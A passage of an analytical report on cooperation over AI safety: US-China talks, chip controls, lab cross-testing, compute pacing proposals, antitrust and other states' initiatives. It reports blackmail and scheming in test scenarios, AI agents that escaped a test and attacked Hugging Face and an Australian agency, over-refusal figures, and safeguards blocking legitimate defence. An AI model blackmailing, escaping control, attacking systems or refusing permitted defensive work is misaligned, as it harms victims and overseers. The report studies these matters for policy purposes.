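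Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them independently rated how far the United States and China agreed on each subject, and settled differences between their ratings by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
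| Moderate | Fragile performance, bias, systems nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on subjects such as product reliability, where cooperation is least necessary because companies already have a commercial reason to act. It is only moderate on dangerous capabilities, where the rest of the world has more at stake.

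A joint test for biological or chemical weapons would need a lot of work because the American and Chinese approaches differ. American documents focus on whether a model makes such weapons easier to build than they would be with an internet search, so evaluators have to measure how much the model helps someone. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. That approach mainly requires checking whether a model produces forbidden text. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing direct questions and still help a patient user who broke the task into harmless-looking steps. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the reference from a later one.

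The sample is also limited, with documents from a wide range of Chinese companies but only three American ones. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that has since been rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss that change and expect American policy to keep some of its main features, including work on technical standards and limited talks with China.

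Even a perfect sample would show only that officials and companies in both countries write about the same problems. That overlap makes a conversation easier to start, but we can't infer from it whether either government would pay for a test, accept the other's results or delay a model that failed.

### Safety in parallel or safety by agreement

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and that the two countries should pursue "AI safety in parallel." Each would make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. They would also share information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, if necessary sharing only general approaches where technical details could help a rival. Sheehan would even want an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

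The dialogue would also let each side learn how seriously the other takes a danger. Sheehan doesn't expect either side's officials to believe the other's promises, but experts who question each other for a day can usually tell whether the other side has done serious work on a problem. Without that contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win, and to use this as a reason to hurry.

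Safety in parallel works better for research and testing than for restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can depend on spotting a rival's secret progress quickly, and talks about testing methods don't reveal how capable the other side's unreleased models are. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

Sheehan also insists that the United States should not loosen its controls on chip exports in exchange for Chinese safety work. Sheehan thinks a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession won't do it well, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want concessions.

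There is also an economic argument for refusing to bargain over safety work that both countries want anyway. Suppose testing its models costs China 6 and is worth 8 to China. China will test them without any inducement. But if the United States offers chips in return, Chinese negotiators have a reason to claim that testing is worth only 4 and to delay it until they get the chips. If testing really is worth only 4 to China, a concession worth 3 would change its decision, as long as the United States could verify that the tests were genuine. Refusing to bargain over a costly pause would therefore mean giving up one of the few inducements the United States has.

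Other proposals would go beyond parallel efforts. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. A common minimum would probably require a bigger change in the United States than in China, where models must already be registered and tested, as Sheehan explains.

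Chinese officials describe the dialogue as part of a wider relationship. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak. In *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, the reporter Wang Qi (2026) writes that Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the "fairness" the two presidents had endorsed as consulting each other and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantages." Wang Yi said "reciprocity" includes addressing each other's concerns. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University of China, told Wang Qi that the two countries should meet each other halfway.

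Wang Yi and Diao were talking about relations in general, but when applied to AI, their principles conflict with Sheehan's advice, because chip controls are among China's main concerns. They also conflict with Bessent's view that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. This is Grieco's problem of relative gains, since each government openly objects to the position the other wants.

American sceptics have three main worries. The first is that technical exchanges would help Chinese developers catch up, which is roughly Trump's reason for not wanting to "open it up." The second is that China could make promises nobody can verify, and the Shenzhen agreement does not address this. The third is that China could use the talks to get the chip controls loosened.

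### Chip controls as a test

The United States began restricting semiconductor exports to China in 2020 and expanded the controls four times under Biden, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Xi attacked the policy as "small yard, high fences" at the Lima meeting where the two presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. In October 2025 the United States agreed to pause an expansion of its export control list as part of a trade truce. By November 2026, Chinese companies could buy chips up to Nvidia's H200 with a license, but nothing more advanced.

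Roytburg reports that loosening these controls was one of Xi's main requests at the Washington summit. Two months later, on November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. When Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he also said that the proper chip restrictions would be in place.

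So far, the AI talks haven't visibly won China any relief from chip controls, and tighter controls haven't ended the talks. This suggests that dialogue and controls can coexist, but it is weak evidence about joint supply because the talks haven't yet required a major concession from either side. China gave up very little by continuing to talk. A harder test would be a joint project in which Chinese evaluators needed advanced American chips, or a pause during which China believed that the controls would leave it permanently behind.

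The controls could make a pause more feasible, because in Gan's model an agreement never holds if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. But a government that feels deliberately held back may also be less willing to agree to a pause.

Access to chips may also be losing its value as an inducement. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. As with nuclear fuel, the leverage depends on having few competing suppliers. If the United States wants to trade chips for verified restraint, it will have more to offer before China can make comparable chips.

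### What they have supplied

The next table sets the record against the five kinds of safety goods.

| Good | What the two governments have promised or discussed | What they had delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and tests | An exchange of testing practices, according to Bessent | No announced joint test or publication |
| Technical standards | "Joint guardrails," according to Trump | No agreed text |
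| Incident warnings | A bilateral channel, in both governments' texts | A channel still being set up in mid-November |
| Defensive access to powerful models | No announced plan | No announced access |
| Restraint | Human control of nuclear weapons, in both governments' statements, and of major military actions, according to Bessent | No way to check either promise, and no limit on AI development |

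The United States and China have so far delivered regular contact. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and officials from both countries now have a recurring occasion to discuss AI. That may make later cooperation easier, but it doesn't yet enable other countries to run a test or receive a warning. The incident channel is the promise the two governments are closest to keeping, since they mainly need to name the offices that will answer it and agree on what they must report.

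## What leading AI developers have supplied jointly

AI developers have delivered more than the two governments. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, and in December 2026 they jointly warned the public about weaknesses in internet encryption. Several developers' leaders say they want an agreement to slow down, but no group of developers has announced one.

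### The 2025 cross-tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. Each company switched off some of its models' usual filters because they would have interfered with the tests. All the models were already public. The companies exchanged results before publishing separate reports on August 27.

Anthropic used an AI agent to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 often did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. In separate fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%.

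OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas.

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying a developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Slightly better than o3, the best OpenAI model |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safety training | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | Refused as many as 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made up more |
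| Avoiding scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first |

Neither company treated these results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using its tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had written some of its trick prompts to exploit its own models' weaknesses, which may have made those prompts easier for Claude to resist. The exercise was more useful for finding blind spots, because each company's models faced situations that its own staff hadn't thought of.

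The results were a public good, but a short-lived one, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out. The tests should stay useful for longer. Anthropic was also preparing to release several of its own tests for anyone to use. Bowman and colleagues thought this would help more developers than further exchanges would, since exchanges take a lot of work to arrange. They expected exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing.

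The two companies don't appear to have published a second round. In a later study, participants in an Anthropic fellowship program and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted. The models often responded very differently from one another. The study wasn't an exchange in which rivals tested each other's models.

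### A warning that depends on secrecy

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The flaws don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

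The companies did not disclose which algorithms were vulnerable, how they discovered the weaknesses, or exactly when. They promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not promise to stop looking for weaknesses, arguing that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway.

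The companies supplied a public good by warning others to switch to the new standards sooner, while keeping secret which algorithm could be attacked and how. A bank can protect itself with the warning alone, but an attacker needs the withheld details. If the companies had published everything, attackers could have started work at once, while banks would still have needed months to replace their systems.

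Contributions to the two parts also combine in different ways. The warning is a best-shot good because one credible warning is enough for everyone, and having two rivals confirm the danger makes the warning more credible. The secret is a weakest-link good because a leak from either company would expose it, so it is harder to keep when a second company knows it.

Attackers learn from even a vague warning that a weakness exists. Suppose they have a 3% chance of discovering it each month without a warning and a 5% chance with one. If the bank would take 36 months to switch without the warning, attackers have a 67% chance of finding the weakness before it does. If the warning persuades the bank to switch within seven months, their chance falls to 30%, so the warning is worth giving as long as the bank acts on it.

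Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two other attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so secrecy had less value, and other researchers could learn from the attacks without putting anyone's data at risk.

The companies reported the December findings to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it on what to disclose. A bank in Brazil received the warning for free, but it can't tell from the statement which of its systems to replace first. That information is a club good, and the US government is the only government the companies have so far named as having access.

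General warnings can have many more suppliers because they contain no secrets. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### The calls to slow down

Restraint has been much harder to supply. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter that described a collective action problem in which each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatures.

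The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, though the scientists' signatures did not commit anyone else at their companies. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN they supported the idea. Meta declined to comment. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

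The letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis. Amodei cited this incident, along with AI's growing role in building its own successors, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published on September 12. He proposed three steps:

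1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access within hours, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right. The first step was the easiest to copy because a company can take it regardless of what its rivals do. The second would require the companies to agree on what to limit.

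### The search for a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would show competitors where it stood. Sam Altman hoped the field could agree on "common limits," according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal by the blogger thezvi. Altman also thought discussing perplexity could help companies set the safety standards they had promised at the White House in September.

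Pachocki wanted the whole industry to use pretraining loss as a speed limit, to guard against AI systems that improve themselves without monitoring. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 that pretraining loss alone isn't enough. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table shows some figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

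| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general index of capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. If they design the rewards badly, models can learn to score highly without doing the task properly.

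Comparing companies would be difficult too, because the loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into units, as thezvi points out. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by measuring the loss per character of both companies' models on the same secret text. That wouldn't answer Kaplan's main objection, because the evaluator would still be measuring only the first stage of training.

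Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability benchmarks for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. In September, Anthropic had proposed three measures of its own, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The first was the share of AI research that Claude leads, which was 26% in August. The second was how well the company monitors its AI agents, and the third was how it divides its computing power. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work.

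A combination of checks is harder to game than a single number, but it is also harder to write into an agreement. If one company passes four checks out of five and its rival passes a different four, they still have to decide which of them should slow down. A limit on pretraining most hurts the company that expects to gain most from bigger pretrained models, so each company has a reason to prefer a measure on which its own plans look safe.

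### Could two companies set the standard?

Two companies can't bind a third, but their example may influence it. Amodei relies partly on what he calls a "race to the top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

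The use of outside evaluators is the best recent example of a practice that spread. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on the day Amodei announced it. Seventeen days later, on September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control: model monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards.

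This resembles the laboratory finding that groups did best with one leader and a quick first follower. But the Hugging Face attack and White House pressure may explain the Accord just as well as Anthropic's example does. The Accord also falls short of what Amodei asked for, because it allows outside auditors to have less access than employees. It creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

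Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when the most responsible company is also in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit doesn't justify the speedup if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

The leaders need a government to bind companies that don't want to take part. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the overall pace of AI development and the use of AI to improve itself. The leaders could instead withhold something valuable, such as access to their best models for finding security flaws, from companies that don't meet the standard. But competitors that agree to shut out another company risk an antitrust case over a group boycott.

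### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, so the Forum is a small group of large beneficiaries, the kind of group Olson thought most likely to supply a public good.

The Frontier Model Forum supplies both club goods and public goods. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. A startup outside the Forum doesn't see those reports, though it may benefit if a member fixes a flaw that attackers could have used elsewhere. In 2023, the Forum and several philanthropists set up a fund, with an initial sum of more than $10 million, to pay for independent safety research. Other developers can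 use whatever the researchers publish.

The fund is tiny compared with what the members spend on AI, and far below the "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development that the scientists who met in Venice wanted for safety and verification. Free riding helps explain the fund's small size, since any extra research a member pays for would benefit all its competitors. Members have a better reason to exchange warnings, because each receives warnings from the others in return.

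### Why companies cooperate

A good reputation for safety helps a company recruit staff, as Amodei's story suggests, and perhaps raise money. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. A joint safety project such as a shared test is attractive because it helps reassure governments without slowing growth much, but a long pause could frighten investors.

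Companies also suffer from each other's accidents. For example, if an accident at one company would cost each of its two rivals $500 million in lost customers and new restrictions, a shared safety method that cuts the chance of that accident by 10 percentage points is worth $50 million to each rival, even if they bear no legal liability. This may be why Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

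Avoiding regulation can be a motive too. When the six companies signed the Accord, Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, so a visible effort could help them keep that freedom. But Amodei and the signatories of the employees' letter asked for more government involvement, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid all regulation. A more cynical explanation is that the leading companies want rules that suit them.

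### Competition law

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat an agreement between competitors simply to limit output as illegal whatever its effects. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to slow capability development looks like a simple agreement to limit output. Two companies that fund safety research together, while each sets its own release dates, face much less legal risk.

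One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that a 1978 Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from accepting safety as a justification for less competition. In that case, the Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The leaders' public promises might persuade others to follow, but they can also become evidence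 against the leaders in court.

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, although many wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what they would allow. Companies could, for instance, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Such advice would be useful because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

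A government could avoid much of the problem by setting the speed limit itself. The companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

### Do joint standards protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the leading companies want safety rules to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse." *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that expensive rules would crush new companies while large ones could easily afford them. It also questions the independence of METR, an evaluator Amodei recommends, because one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership.

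The objection about cost is partly right. If audits cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting companies whose models are well below the frontier, which are also the least likely to cause a catastrophe.

An exemption doesn't help a challenger that is about to overtake the leaders. A speed limit lets smaller companies catch up, as the follower does in Gan's model when the leader pauses, but stops them from moving ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which critics can fairly quote against him. Supporters can reply that companies won't volunteer for a plan that would lose them their position, and that a limit has to apply to challengers too, since a dangerous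 model is just as dangerous when a new company builds it.

A limit that prevents a catastrophe may also protect the companies that proposed it, so both sides could be right about the same rule. It therefore matters who sets the limit. Aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors can release their models. If an independent body publishes the test and applies it equally to OpenAI and to a startup, the startup can at least find out how to pass. If OpenAI and Anthropic chose the threshold in private, the startup couldn't tell whether it had failed because its model was dangerous or because it competed with them.

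## How other states and developers respond

Governments outside the United States and China have signed many statements about AI safety, but the two powers have not yet produced a joint test or standard for them to adopt. Other governments have therefore worked with one of the two, worked with each other, or made their own rules. Their choices give some idea of what might persuade them to follow a joint US-Chinese lead.

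### The two UN resolutions of 2024

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American proposal in favor of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. American diplomats had negotiated it with 120 countries for more than three months (VOA, 2024). It had 123 co-sponsors, including China, which joined at the last minute (Bloomberg, 2024). On July 1 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution urging rich countries to help poorer ones benefit from AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*).

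Sponsoring either text required little of a government, because General Assembly resolutions aren't legally binding and no sponsor had to test a model, pay for research or accept an inspection. The June 25 draft of the Chinese text, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists fewer than 40 co-sponsors, so more than 100 other governments signed up within a week.

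A government's sponsorship of a nonbinding resolution is weak evidence that it would accept costly testing rules. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 40% of governments would accept the rules, and that 95% of those governments would sponsor the resolution, as would 75% of the rest. Sponsorship then raises the probability that a government would accept the rules from 40% to only 46%. Joining an agreement that requires members to pay for inspections would be stronger evidence if 60% of the governments willing to accept the rules would join, but only 5% of the others. A government that joined would then have an 89% probability of accepting the rules.

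American policy changed a great deal after the 2024 resolutions. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against, according to the United Nations record. In September President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. A new president explains much of the change, but any other sponsoring country could also change governments.

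### What third states have joined

| Initiative | Position in late 2026 | United States | China | Relation to the two powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Companies must comply to sell in the EU | Companies must comply to sell in the EU | Bypasses both |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten members, first joint guide | Member | Not a member | Works with one |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, not yet fully operating | Not a member | Founder and host | Follows China |
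| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Panel publishing, second dialogue due in May 2027 | Voted against the panel's members | Wants the UN in the central role | Open to both, led by neither |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Urges both to act |
| Paris Call | Six governments and ten companies at signing | Companies signed, government did not | No signatories | Bypasses both governments |

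The European Union has gone furthest on its own. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. That may be true of models sold in Europe, but the Act can't stop a company from training and using a dangerous model entirely outside Europe.

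The network of AI safety institutes links government bodies that test models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it completed its first guide to good practice, a public good that anyone can read, supplied by ten governments rather than two.

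China's main project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026 (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*), and seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). No major Western democracy is a founding member. China says WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries, so its members may have joined more for the technology than for safety.

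Finland and Norway organized the largest initiative without either power. Twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21. It called for mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a possible international institution that could verify compliance. Signing did not commit the leaders to any of these measures. The statement also created no agency and set no capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

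Some signatories had experienced the danger themselves. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that month that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government agency in June. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating its own developers, so it had a strong reason to want rules for foreign ones.

The Paris Call of November 9 brought in some of those companies. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of their non-sensitive findings. If they keep that promise, two leading American developers will have helped supply a public good without their government taking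 part. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doubts they will, saying in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such agreements fail without regulators to follow them up.

Several states have avoided choosing between the United States and China. Kenya belongs to the testing network with the United States and signed the September call. It is also a founding member of WAICO, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Kazakhstan and South Africa also signed the call and joined WAICO. Joining every group makes sense for a country like Kenya as long as none of them demands much. If the two powers adopted different testing standards and each wanted its partners to use only its own, Kenya would have to choose. A joint standard would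 spare it that choice, which is one reason it might follow the two powers.

*Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) reports that third states learn more from each other than talk of a two-country race suggests. Singh's team used software to compare the topics in more than 70 national AI strategies published since 2016. European countries formed one cluster and Latin American countries another, with Spain in both. The United States and China didn't cluster with any other country, because each concentrated on global dominance, research and scientific expertise. This is evidence about what governments write, and most of the strategies are about economic growth and public services. But it suggests that other countries haven't copied either power's national strategy.

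### Developers outside the leading pair

A government can wait years before deciding whether to follow, but a developer close behind the leaders can undo a pause in months. If that developer releases open-weight models, everyone else can use them to undo the pause too.

In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months on several benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI used a broader index of capability and put the average lag at about three months. Both estimates cover only released models. The leading companies keep stronger models for internal use, so the gap between their best models and those anyone can download is wider than either estimate.

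Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic pause while an open-weight developer three months behind them keeps going. If it doesn't rely on copying them, it catches up in three months. In Gan's model, a follower that mostly copied the leader took twice its initial lag to catch up. That would be six months here, so a six-month pause would end just as the developer caught up. With a 12-month lag, the same pause would leave the two companies well ahead.

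A short lag also makes pausing more expensive, because customers have little reason to pay for a model once they can download an equally good one for free. A company with a three-month lead could lose it halfway through a six-month pause, while one with a 12-month lead would stay ahead throughout.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover rivals that an agreement between two American companies would miss. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and Beijing could order these developers to stop releasing them. The two governments would still have to worry about developers in third countries and about models already in circulation, which people can keep improving.

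The lag also determines how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose a closed model finds a new kind of flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need five months to fix it. If attackers can download a comparable model after three months, hospitals are exposed for two months. If the leaders wait two months before warning them, hospitals are exposed for four months.

Open-weight models help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead (Roytburg). A company with that experience will not readily support a joint rule against open-weight models. The leaders could make such a rule more acceptable by guaranteeing defenders help from closed models in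 an emergency.

### What could bring others in

The leaders can offer five main things in return for safety rules. Their bargaining power depends on who controls each one and who would suffer without it.

| Inducement | Who can withhold it | Who loses if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and the few allies in the supply chain | Countries planning large data centers, and the chipmakers |
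| Market access | The EU, the United States and China, each for its own market | Excluded developers and their potential customers |
| Shared benefits, such as money and computing power | Whoever would pay for them | Mostly poorer countries |
| Defensive access to powerful models | The developers and their governments | Hospitals, banks and anyone attackers reach through them |
| Help with testing | Developers, for unreleased models, but nobody for published guides | Foreign testers, and developers whose flaws they would have found |

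The most detailed proposal on chips comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country without a certificate. They would build up to this by giving each chip an identity number, recording every transfer, and auditing some owners at random. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location.

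Belfield thinks the threat would work because few suppliers would have to agree. Many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters control. The chip companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

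The threat of losing access to chips would affect some countries much more than others. Suppose a country would lose 8 units of benefit by adopting the required rules. A Gulf state planning huge data centers might value continued access to chips at 30 and adopt the rules, while a country with no such plans might value it at 2 and ignore them. This suits the goal of restraint fairly well, since the countries that most want chips are the ones most likely to build a frontier model. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the arrangement, and compares the likely complaints to those about the NPT's unequal terms.

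The proposal does not fit a US-China partnership well. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because of the existing chip controls. China could qualify for chips by accepting verified rules, which is more than the present controls offer, but it would be joining a system its rival had designed. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will continue to need enormous computing power. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, or if China starts exporting competitive chips, the threat of withholding chips will be much weaker.

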